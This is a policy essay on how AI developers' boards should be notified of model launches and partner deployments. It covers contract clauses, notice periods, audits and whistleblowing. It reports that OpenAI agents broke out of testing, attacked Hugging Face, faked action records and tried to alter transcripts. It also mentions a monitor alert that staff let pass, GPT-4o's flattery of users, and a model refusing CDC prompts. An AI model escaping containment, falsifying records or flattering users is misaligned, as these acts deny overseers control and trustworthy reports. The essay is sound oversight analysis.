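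Partners have fair reasons to resist some of this. Microsoft both invests in OpenAI and competes with it, and the October terms let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others, so it won't want OpenAI's product teams to see its launch plans. To address this, the contract can allow only the safety contact, the reviewers and the directors to read a notice.

The developer can't add these terms to an existing contract without the partner's consent, so the board rule should require managers to seek them in every new or amended agreement. If a partner refuses a term, managers should tell the directors before signing and explain what the company will be unable to see or stop. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement twice in about six months, so chances to add these terms may come up fairly often.

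### Claude in Palantir's Maven system

A developer may know little about how a partner uses its model. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and help match them with weapons. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

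Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, because the company has no access to that information. He also said he thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision had been followed. The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the Pentagon used the model. The criticism is fair, although Amodei did present this as his opinion. In a board paper, managers should separate what a contract requires from what they have observed.

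Anthropic's lack of access is well documented because it sued the Pentagon over a separate dispute. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic's usage policy for this work is purely contractual, so the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

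The military version, Claude Gov, also has weaker safeguards than the commercial one. Anthropic can detect harmful activity on the commercial version in real time and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's managers could have told the directors about all these differences in advance, without learning anything about a particular operation.

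Anthropic would also have known about each new version, because a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own and Anthropic has to train and supply any replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. Each delivery is therefore a natural time to notify the board, even if everything after it is secret.

Palantir denies responsibility for the strike. It told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also denies that AI picks the targets.

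The Pentagon has publicly said only that it is investigating. Officials involved in its unreleased review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and too much reliance on Maven all contributed. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records, though it isn't clear why. Palantir has since added features that look for such inconsistencies.

Notifying Anthropic's board would almost certainly not have prevented the strike. The directors would never have seen the target list, and the database had wrongly labelled the site for years. But if they had heard beforehand that a partner planned to use Claude in targeting, they could have asked, without access to military secrets, what the system did with old data and whether its users understood that.

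### Why a right to suspend can backfire

The Pentagon objects strongly to suppliers that keep control over how it uses their products. It wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of contracts involving national security systems. Government lawyers argued that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" over its views on safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

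Even asking how a partner uses a model can cause trouble. In a memo supporting the designation, Pentagon official Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He said that Palantir had told the Pentagon of an inquiry about the mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Mathews reports that Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use in question.

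Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August the district court found it unlawful, noting that the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 in a parallel case. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

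That concern could apply to a model that refuses a task because of its training, even if its developer has no off switch. In a milder case in 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

A commander has good reason to worry about losing a tool during an operation. For military work, a developer should settle the permitted uses before delivery and limit any suspension to new versions and new uses. It can also agree to a gradual withdrawal. Anthropic offered something like this during its dispute with the Pentagon, when it promised to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting military operations.

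Sankar said that by October the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's new models came from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, and that users who build applications choose among them. The directors of those AI companies now face much the same problem. A list of approved applications would soon be out of date, because users can switch models without a new contract.

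### Classified work and confidential customers

A company's security clearance does not entitle every director to hear classified details. A contractor may still be able to describe a use in general terms, such as "supports targeting", without naming an operation or a place. The government would have to approve that description. A director with the right clearance might receive more detail.

If the government won't allow even a general description, managers should tell the board so before delivery. The directors should then assume that the customer will use the model for everything the contract permits. This may overstate what happens, but it is safer than taking silence to mean that the model has only harmless uses.

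Commercial secrecy is easier to deal with. A cloud reseller that has promised not to reveal a bank's or hospital's name or prompts can still report that, for the first time, a customer plans to use the model to recommend treatments. If only one hospital fits that description, the safety contact can keep the details confidential and tell directors about the type of use.

### Open weights

If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter or switch it off. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own download page but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

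Board notice of an open-weight release must come before the weights go online, with enough time for directors to stop it. The test results should cover a version from which testers have tried to remove the safeguards, since some users will do the same. The October 2025 agreement lets OpenAI publish the weights of models that meet "requisite capability criteria". The announcement doesn't give the criteria, but managers could attach to the notice the company's assessment of whether the model meets them.

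Publishing weights lets outside researchers examine the model and lets customers keep sensitive data on their own machines. A developer can first offer the model through its own service and watch how people misuse it before publishing the weights. The directors should receive a second notice before publication, even if they raised no objection to the hosted version, because the company will lose its ability to correct mistakes once the weights are public.

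The same reasoning applies, less strongly, when a developer gives weights to one partner. A contract still binds that partner, and there are fewer copies. But if the partner runs the model on a network the developer can't reach, the developer loses most of its practical control.

### When a partner's use should reach the board

Directors do not need a separate notice about most of what partners do with a model. For example, when a reseller already sells an office assistant to many customers, a new customer can go on the monthly list or may not need reporting at all. Three kinds of change should be reported to directors separately.

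*A new class of use* changes what can go wrong. Examples include moving from summarising intelligence to proposing targets, or from answering patients' questions to recommending treatment.

*A large increase in scale* matters too, but the number of users can be a very poor measure of it. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. A trigger based on users would have shown a drop from 50 to one, even though the number of strikes planned was the same. For systems that act or recommend actions, the partner should count decisions rather than users.

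*A loss of the developer's safeguards* should require notice even if the partner has its own. The partner's safeguards may be better, but the developer's evaluation results no longer cover the whole product. Claude's reported role in Maven would have met this test because of the weaker monitoring, and it would probably have met the other two.

The following clause is illustrative. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the partner and the country.

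> 1. The Partner will not let anyone outside its test staff use a Covered Model, even in a limited trial, until the Developer's Contact approves that use in writing.
> 2. The Partner will notify the Developer's Contact at least [number] days before it offers the model for a new class of use or in a new country, removes or weakens a Developer safeguard, or expects use to exceed [number] times the latest forecast.
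> 3. Each party will name a Contact and a deputy. The Developer may share the Partner's plans only with its safety reviewers, legal advisers and directors.
> 4. The Partner will keep a dated log of model versions, countries, classes of use and safety decisions, and will provide it on request. The log need not contain prompts or customers' names.
> 5. If the Developer reasonably believes the model poses a serious risk, it may suspend new users, new uses and new versions. It may end existing uses only under an agreed withdrawal plan that protects human life.
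> 6. If the law forbids full notice, the Partner will say so and provide the fullest description the law allows.

The developer's board rule needs a matching sentence that forbids the Contact from clearing a use until the directors have received any notice they are due. The number of days in paragraph 2 must also exceed the board's notice period, so that managers have time to prepare the notice.

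## Choosing the board's power, the notice period and the contents

A board needs the most power over events the company can't undo. Managers can withdraw a bad chatbot update within days, so a report afterwards is usually enough. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so publishing them should require the board's consent. For most launches, which fall between these cases, the board should get about two weeks' notice, or about three weeks of consultation if the model is a capability jump.

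| Event | Board's right | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix, small update or new app for the same product | Later report | Next monthly report |
| New version, new ability or wider class of users | Notice | 10 business days |
| Capability jump, safety threshold the company expects to reach, or skipped review | Consultation | 15 business days |
| First outside release of a model that could credibly contribute to mass deaths or comparable damage; publication of a leading model's weights; delivery to a network the developer can't reach | Approval | 15 business days, then until the vote |

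At OpenAI, where the SSC can already halt a release, these rules would mainly add deadlines.

### The case for and against each right

Reporting small updates later takes managers very little effort and keeps trivia away from directors, but small updates can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI afterwards acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The safety staff's right to add a change to the list of triggers is a less burdensome safeguard against such cases than two weeks' notice of every update would be.

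Notice leaves managers in charge, which suits ordinary launches. Its main danger is that people may take a director's silence as consent. If a launch goes badly, managers can say the board knew, so the notice form should state that a director who doesn't reply has not approved anything. For launches that don't need a separate message, the monthly list can serve as notice if it goes out early enough. A list sent on the 15th that covers the following calendar month gives at least two weeks' warning.

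Consultation makes sense for a capability jump because the company must then decide how much risk to accept, and directors as well as engineers should have a say in that decision. Managers could still wait out the 15 days and launch as planned, but they would first have to answer the directors' questions in writing and explain why they rejected any advice.

Advisers who learn of a plan only after it is public can do little except protest. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The members were outside advisers, not directors.

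The right to approve launches is the most controversial because it blurs the line between management and oversight. Directors who vote for a launch share responsibility for it and may judge it less critically afterwards. They may also approve whatever managers bring them, and managers can then use the vote to deflect blame.

These are good reasons to keep the list of approvals short, but not to leave it empty. Delaware law requires a board to approve a merger, and few people think this turns directors into managers. Publishing a leading model's weights is more like a merger than a product update, since it is rare, important and very hard to reverse.

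Schuett and colleagues think ethics boards with binding powers are likely to be more effective, but expect many companies to resist creating them. A company might more readily accept a binding vote on two or three steps a year than on every launch.

### How banks divide the decision

Banks have a similar problem, because a new financial product can make money for years before anyone sees the risk. Bank supervisors generally leave decisions about individual products to managers and specialist staff, and give the board a say over policy and major risks.

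Under the European Banking Authority's (EBA's) *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025), a bank in the EU needs a written policy on new products, and its management body must approve it. The management body includes executives and the people who supervise them. The policy defines "new product" and "significant changes" and names the staff who take part in each decision. The EBA (2025) took comments on the draft until November 2025 but proposed hardly any changes to the rules on new products.

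In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The OCC's *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017) tells managers to inform the board of all material new activities and what they found when investigating the risks. The board or one of its committees should then consider whether the activity fits the bank's strategy and risk appetite.

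| Task | EBA draft | OCC bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Set the policy | Management body approves it | Managers write it; board oversees them |
| Assess a product beforehand | Compliance staff write an opinion; risk staff examine several scenarios | Managers investigate and consult risk, legal, compliance and other staff |
| Approve a product | Risk and compliance staff take part; the bank's policy names the others | Bank decides who approves; board or committee considers the fit with strategy and risk |
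| Inform the board | No separate duty for each product | Managers report all material new activities |
| Inform the supervisor | No duty in the new-product rules | Managers discuss plans first, particularly large departures from the business plan |

The American guidance is close to a board notification rule, although it sets no number of days. It would also have covered ChatGPT, because the OCC counts a product as "expanded" when a bank offers it beyond its current customers or through a new channel, and OpenAI did both with ChatGPT.

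AI developers should copy the rule in the European draft that lets a bank's risk staff insist that a change to an existing product go through the full approval process, even if the business side considers it minor. If OpenAI's safety staff had held a similar power in 2023, they could have insisted on the full process for GPT-4 Turbo, regardless of what Altman said about a legal exemption.

The comparison with banks is limited because banks must hold capital against losses and government examiners review their new activities. An AI developer has far less outside supervision, and the worst harm from a model could fall on people who never dealt with the company. The table of rights at the start of this section therefore requires board approval in a few cases where bank supervisors might accept a report.

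### Speed and competition

Managers will object that a rival could launch while they wait for directors to finish reading. Delay is a serious disadvantage at the frontier. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". On that view, a two-week delay would matter too.

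A notice period doesn't have to delay a launch, though. Staff spend weeks preparing a major launch, and directors can read and ask questions while engineers reserve servers and write documentation. The rule causes delay mainly when managers want to decide and launch within a fortnight. They are most tempted to do that when a competitor has just surprised them, which is also when a second opinion is most useful. Schuett and colleagues note that after ChatGPT appeared, Google spoke of "recalibrating" the level of risk it would take. A board should hear about such a change before it hears about the resulting product.

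Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a much longer wait before a developer uses a new frontier model in its own AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on AI that improves AI among five principles for legislation. The developer would wait 60 to 90 days after training the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

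Critics of the plan mostly think the waits are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the inadequacy of 14 days nearly leaves him speechless. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Forecasts like this depend heavily on their assumptions, but the reasoning about the previous model is sound. It also applies to a board's notice period, because a company that waits two weeks to use or sell its newest model still has a very good one in the meantime.

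Amodei's wait serves a different purpose from a board's notice period. It is meant to slow a feedback loop, and it could pass without any director knowing about it. But the notice period could fit inside a long enough wait. With a 60-day wait, staff could test the model for 30 days and the board could have its 15 business days, or 21 calendar days, with nine days to spare. With a 14-day wait, the directors would need the notice on the day training finished, before there were any useful test results. Anthropic would therefore have to lengthen its wait to fit a proper consultation inside it.

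### What part-time directors can judge

Directors who can't judge the design of a hacking test can still find out whether staff finished the planned tests, who disagrees with the launch, and what the company couldn't reverse.

An articulate executive can give a layperson a satisfying answer to almost any question, so directors need technical help from someone who doesn't report to the person in charge of the launch. Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting a member of the technical safety team to help interpret results, or hiring an outside firm. The board should choose its outside expert and agree on pay and confidentiality well before any launch, because a search could easily take up the whole notice period.

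A company can also appoint directors with the right knowledge, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. That helps a great deal, but Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it, and the same could happen with an expert committee of directors. Managers should therefore finish their own review before they send the notice.

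### Who should receive the notice

The full board has the most power over managers, so it has to know about important launches. But it is slow to assemble and often includes the executives who want to launch. A committee of independent directors can meet sooner and go into more detail, but it can't do much about its concerns if the rest of the board doesn't know about the launch.

The sensible arrangement is to send the same notice to every independent director at once and let a committee do the questioning. If the launch needs the board's approval, the committee would vote on it. To handle disagreement between an ethics board and the directors, Schuett and colleagues mention letting the directors override a decision only with the same majority that adopted it. Applied to a committee of directors, this rule would make a unanimous refusal final, because the full board could not unanimously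 override it without the votes of the committee's own members. A company that finds this too strong could instead let two-thirds of the independent directors override a refusal.

A nonprofit parent should receive the notice directly, because notice to the subsidiary's board could miss some of the parent's directors. At OpenAI, that means sending it to the SSC. A trust like Anthropic's LTBT should also get a copy, but that copy must never count as notice to the board.

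The chief executive is often a member of the body that receives the notice, as has happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Four rules deal with most of the problem:

- What an executive director already knows does not count as notice to the board.
- The chief executive may present the plan and answer questions, but then leaves the room.
- The head of safety speaks to the independent directors without the chief executive present.
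- The chief executive does not vote on the launch, chair the discussion or count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote.

Schuett and colleagues point out that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction stops a launch if the board must approve it, but lets the launch go ahead if the board only has to be notified or consulted. Two directors should therefore be enough to hold a meeting and question managers, even if a binding vote needs more.

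### Setting the clock

It is better to base the notice period on what directors have to do than to pick a round number. For an ordinary launch, they might need ten business days: two to read the notice and send questions, two for managers to answer, two to arrange and hold a meeting, three for staff to repeat a doubtful test, and one to decide whether to press for a delay.

A capability jump needs a longer notice period, mainly because the tests are harder. Fifteen days allows three for reading, three for answers, two for the meeting, five for more tests, one for the directors' advice and one for the managers' reply. Some tests, such as a trial in which novices attempt the steps of a biological attack, can take weeks, so the committee should be able to extend the period once, by up to ten business days, for a test that it names. A company should describe this as a limited power to delay.

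Schuett and colleagues describe very different notice periods at Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions at Facebook and Instagram. Members get at least eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person, but only two days' notice of a remote one. Eight weeks would be unworkable for model launches. Two days is enough to arrange a video call, but not to read test results and question them. The Oversight Board also requires members to acknowledge each notice, which an AI company should copy because it prevents arguments about who received what.

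The following timetable is for a hypothetical model that staff want to release on April 27, 2027. The model is a capability jump, so the directors have a right to be consulted.

| Date in 2027 | Business day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 16 | – | Staff propose the release date |
| Friday, March 19 | – | General counsel decides that the launch requires consultation |
| Friday, April 2 | – | Staff finish the main tests |
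| Monday, April 5 | 0 | Managers send the complete notice |
| Tuesday, April 6 | 1 | Recipients acknowledge it |
| Thursday, April 8 | 3 | Directors send written questions |
| Tuesday, April 13 | 6 | Managers answer |
| Thursday, April 15 | 8 | Committee meets and asks for another round of hacking tests |
| Thursday, April 22 | 13 | Staff deliver the results |
| Friday, April 23 | 14 | Committee gives its advice |
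| Monday, April 26 | 15 | Chief executive replies in writing; consultation ends |
| Tuesday, April 27 | – | Earliest public announcement and release |

If the launch needed only ordinary notice, managers could send the notice as late as Monday, April 12. If the launch needed approval, the same timetable would apply, but it could not go ahead on April 27 unless the board voted in favour.

The notice period should start only when the notice is complete. If managers send the notice on April 5 without the main test results and supply them on April 12, the earliest release date moves to May 4. This rule would give managers a reason to finish testing before they write to the board.

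### Emergencies and changes of plan

A notification rule should never delay a change that makes a model safer. Managers must be free to withdraw a model, block a feature or fix a security hole immediately, and they must tell the directors within 24 hours.

Emergencies that call for a release are rarer, and an exception for them is easier to abuse. A developer might, for example, want to give defenders a new model during a large cyberattack. The general counsel and the committee's chair could then agree to shorten the notice to two days, but only for the smallest release that would help. That permission should expire after two weeks unless managers have sent a full notice by then. A competitor's launch should not count as an emergency, or the exception would apply nearly every month. Steps that need approval should have no emergency exception, because directors can vote by telephone within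 hours if the case is urgent.

Changes of plan are more common. On June 24, 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. The government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request* reports that OpenAI complied but opposed a permanent requirement for such previews. The model was open to everyone by July 9, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026). Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks.

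Under a board rule, the government's request should not have restarted the notice period, because it made the launch smaller and slower. Managers should still have told the directors about it within a day, since outside officials were now deciding who could use the model. The later move to full public release widened access again, so it needed its own notice. That need not have delayed OpenAI, because if managers had sent a revised notice on June 24, the ten business days would have ended on July 9.

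Restarting the notice period after each of the "many changes" would punish a company for improving its safeguards. The period should restart only if a change brings the launch forward, widens access, weakens a safeguard or makes the test results in the notice unreliable. Swapping in a newly trained version of the model would usually make the results unreliable. A long delay can too, if attackers have found new methods in the meantime, so managers should confirm the results again when a launch slips by more than a month.

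### What the notice must contain

Managers who want to avoid questions can bury the important part of a notice in a long document, a tactic that Schuett and colleagues warn about. Two pages with the records attached should be enough for most launches. The notice should contain:

- the decision sought (for information, advice or approval), the planned date and the people who will get access
- the main test results, next to the levels that staff set before testing, and any tests that staff skipped, cut short or couldn't interpret
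- unresolved objections from staff who built or reviewed the model, in their own words
- the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the known ways around them
- the rollback plan
- a signed statement of which reviews were completed

Knowing what staff did not test is often more useful to a director than knowing the results. For example, a model that passed nine tests looks less safe if staff had planned twelve and did not run the other three.

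The part of the notice that records objections stays manageable if it is limited to people who worked on the launch, with 200 words each and a short reply from managers. These limits address a complaint some manager will make, that every large company has somebody who objects to everything. Objectors should be able to withhold their names. If there are no objections, the notice should say so, because an empty space could also mean that nobody asked.

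A rollback plan should name the person who can withdraw the model and say how long withdrawal would take and what would remain afterwards, such as copies of the weights or stolen data. The OCC expects a bank to choose in advance the measurements that would show it needs to abandon a new product. An AI developer could do the same, for instance by deciding before launch how many confirmed cases of serious misuse would make it suspend a feature. Agreeing on that number is much easier before the product has paying customers.

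The signed statement addresses the failures at OpenAI most directly, because in two of those episodes directors relied on what Altman told them about a review. It could read:

> The reviews marked "complete" below were complete on the dates shown, and their records are attached. I know of no other review that company policy requires for this launch, except those marked "exempt". For each exemption, I have named the person who granted it and attached their written reasons.

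Both the executive in charge of the launch and the head of the review body should sign the notification. They would have to compare their information before either signed, so they would quickly catch an honest mistake.

### Leaks and insider trading

Advance notice gives more people confidential information, which raises the risk of a leak. A leak could help competitors by revealing the launch date or attackers by describing an unfixed weakness. The company can show the notice through a secure reading system, mark each copy with the reader's name and leave out technical details that directors don't need, such as prompts that defeat a safeguard.

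Some directors may have ties to a competitor, which was OpenAI's complaint about Shivon Zilis. The other independent directors should decide whether to withhold a notice from a conflicted colleague. If the chief executive made that decision, they could use the risk of leaks as an excuse to keep awkward directors uninformed.

Insider trading became a more pressing issue for Anthropic when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). News about safety and timing can move the price. The shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading when Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay to the next model, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh in *AI* (2026). Someone who had bought 10,000 shares just beforehand would have gained roughly $73,000. The rise may have had other causes, but a regulator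 would question a director who had made that purchase.

American law forbids directors to trade on important information that the company has not made public. Under the simplest safeguard, no one who receives a launch notice may trade the company's shares until at least one full trading day after the announcement. The ban should also cover shares in partners and close competitors, since an OpenAI director who knows about a major launch could try to profit by trading Microsoft's shares.

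If directors receive a notice nearly every month, they might almost never be free to trade the company's shares. They can still sell through a trading plan that fixes sales in advance, if they adopt it while they have no inside information. SEC rules require them to wait at least 90 days after adopting the plan before the first trade. This is inconvenient for directors who receive much of their pay in shares, but the inconvenience is fairly small compared with the benefit of knowing what the company is about to release.

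## Checking that the rule is followed

The main way to check that a notification rule is followed is to compare, once a year, everything the company launched with every notice the directors received. Someone outside the product team has to keep the list of launches, because managers who don't report a launch to the board may also leave it off their own list. The comparison can't show whether the notices were honest or whether anyone read them, so the board needs a few other checks.

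### Failures and their signs

Most breaches will look like ordinary business decisions when they happen, so they are easier to spot by reviewing a year of launches than by reviewing a single one.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Managers call a launch a preview, test or experiment | Outsiders can sign up or pay; the "preview" has no end date | Classify launches by who gets access |
| Managers split a release into small steps | Several exempt changes to one model within a few months | Compare the model with the last version the board heard about |
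| Managers send notice after fixing the date | Press briefings or customer contracts predate the notice; no notice has ever moved a date | Record the first outside commitment beside the notice date |
| The summary omits bad results | The test plan lists more tests than the notice | Compare the notice with the test plan and the public report on the model |
| Nobody confirmed an exemption | The person who supposedly granted it has no record of doing so | Ask that person directly |
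| Directors never ask a question | A year of minutes contains no questions or follow-up | Record each question, the answer and any action |

Companies often sincerely believe the misleading labels they give their launches. The people who launched ChatGPT, for example, probably did think of it as a research project. Calling a launch a "test" can also hide it. According to NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he was told that the Deployment Safety Board learned of Microsoft's trial in India from reports of Bing's strange behaviour, though Microsoft disputed that the trial used any OpenAI model.

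Directors' silence is harder to interpret, because a good notice may leave nothing to ask. But suppose a careful director would have a question about one notice in four. The chance of that director having no questions about 12 notices in a row would be 0.75^12, or about 3 percent. Such a long silence therefore suggests that directors aren't reading the notices or don't feel free to speak. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman berated Helen Toner for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. That dispute was about published research, but it could have discouraged other directors from asking awkward questions.

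### A launch log that product managers don't control

The company secretary or the internal audit team could keep the log and report to the board's safety committee. Each entry should give the model version, the people who get access, the dates of the notice and the release, and the name of whoever decided whether the launch needed notice.

A letter to Altman from Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, shows why these details matter. Casar asked what level OpenAI had assigned to the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, who had assigned it and on what date. He also asked whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests began. He had asked the company these questions in August and considered its reply insufficient. OpenAI may have had legal or security reasons for saying little in public, but its directors should be able to get the answers from a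 log in minutes.

Staff will sometimes forget to fill in a log by hand. The company's deployment software can instead create an entry whenever someone opens a model to new users, and block any release that nobody has classified. The log also needs protection from the company's models. According to Casar, investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that AI agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter transcripts. The log's keeper should therefore store a copy that neither product staff nor the models can edit.

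The reviewing body should send its decision directly to whoever keeps the log. If the executive in charge of the launch relays it instead, the directors are again relying on one person's word, as they were with the disputed legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A company launched 40 products and updates in a year. Managers decided that 12 met a trigger and the other 28 were exempt. "Late" means that notice arrived after the deadline but before the release, and "missed" means that no notice arrived before the release.

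On-time rate = 9 ÷ 12 = 75 percent

Late rate = 2 ÷ 12 = 17 percent

Missed rate = 1 ÷ 12 = 8 percent

With so few launches, each one moves a rate by 8 percentage points, so a fall from 75 to 67 percent the next year would mean very little. The directors should look at the three failures individually, because a missed notice for a model with unusual hacking ability is much more serious than a notice that came one day late for a new image feature.

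These rates also depend on managers having classified all 40 launches correctly. To test this, the auditor reads the original records for 10 randomly chosen launches from the 28 classified as exempt, and finds one that should have had a notice.

Estimated wrong exemptions = 28 × (1 ÷ 10) = 2.8

| | Managers' classification | Estimate after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that needed notice | 12 | 14.8 |
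| On time | 9 (75%) | 9 (61%) |
| Late | 2 (17%) | 2 (14%) |
| Missed | 1 (8%) | 3.8 (26%) |

The sample turned up only one mistake, but that tripled the estimated share of missed notices. The estimate is very rough, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level, one error in a sample of ten is compatible with one to nine wrong exemptions among the 28. The auditor should therefore read the other 18. Even a sample of ten with no errors would not have settled the matter, because if five of the 28 exemptions were wrong, a random ten would miss all five about 9 percent of the time.

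Sampling is more useful when a company has too many small updates to read. If an auditor checked 60 out of 400 and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 5 percent, or 20 updates. The auditor should also read every exemption for a launch labelled a preview, and every exemption granted by someone with a stake in the release date. The auditor must leave those results out of the estimate, because those launches were chosen for being suspicious.

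The log may be incomplete. Suppose it lists 40 launches, and the auditor finds 20 launches in customer release notes, billing records and partner contracts, 19 of which are in the log. The log then covers roughly 95 percent of launches, which suggests that the true total is about 42 (40 ÷ 0.95). Those sources won't include a model that only staff use, so the auditor also needs the records of internal access.

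National Law Review reports that California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, and the audit could conveniently take place then. The auditor must be free to choose which months and records to examine. Casar complained that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using an improvised message board since May.

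### Would a direct line to directors have helped?

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprinted the opening of the report.

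OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes safety reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety practices faster and said it had slowed some AI development. His reply appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report.

The two employees would probably have got a better hearing if they could have contacted directors themselves. Their complaint was simple enough for a part-time director to understand, and the executives refused because of the release schedule, which the SSC has the power to change. There is some evidence that directors act on such messages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that he sent a memo about weak security to a couple of board members and that the board then "hassled leadership about security", according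 to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

It is much less clear that a direct line would have prevented the attack. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that staff had raised security concerns with the board and top executives over the years. Some thought that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, after the attack.

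Some of the warning signs also called for more technical judgment than a director could offer. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Directors would probably not have read that alert better than the staff on duty, but they could have asked months earlier who was watching the tests and who had the authority to stop them.

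### What the existing channels leave out

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) places the Compliance team between staff and directors. Employees who can't resolve a safety concern through normal discussion can take it to Compliance, anonymously if they wish. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC "as appropriate". It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. It could easily have concluded this about the two employees' warning, because top executives had read it and decided to carry on.

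The filter has a purpose, since directors can't settle every technical disagreement in a large company. A direct line could avoid most of those disagreements by covering only breaches of the notification rule:

> Any employee or contractor may tell the safety committee's chair directly and anonymously that a launch lacked a required notice or review, or that a notice was misleading. The chair will reply within five business days. Managers may not screen these messages or try to identify the sender.

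The notification rule should also be a formal company policy. OpenAI's procedure treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and ordinarily to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for general safety concerns.

Employees won't use a direct line to the board if they expect to be punished for it. Aschenbrenner said that he received a formal warning for sending his memo to the board, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. That is only his account, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. The company also alleged that he had shared sensitive information with outsiders, which he denies.

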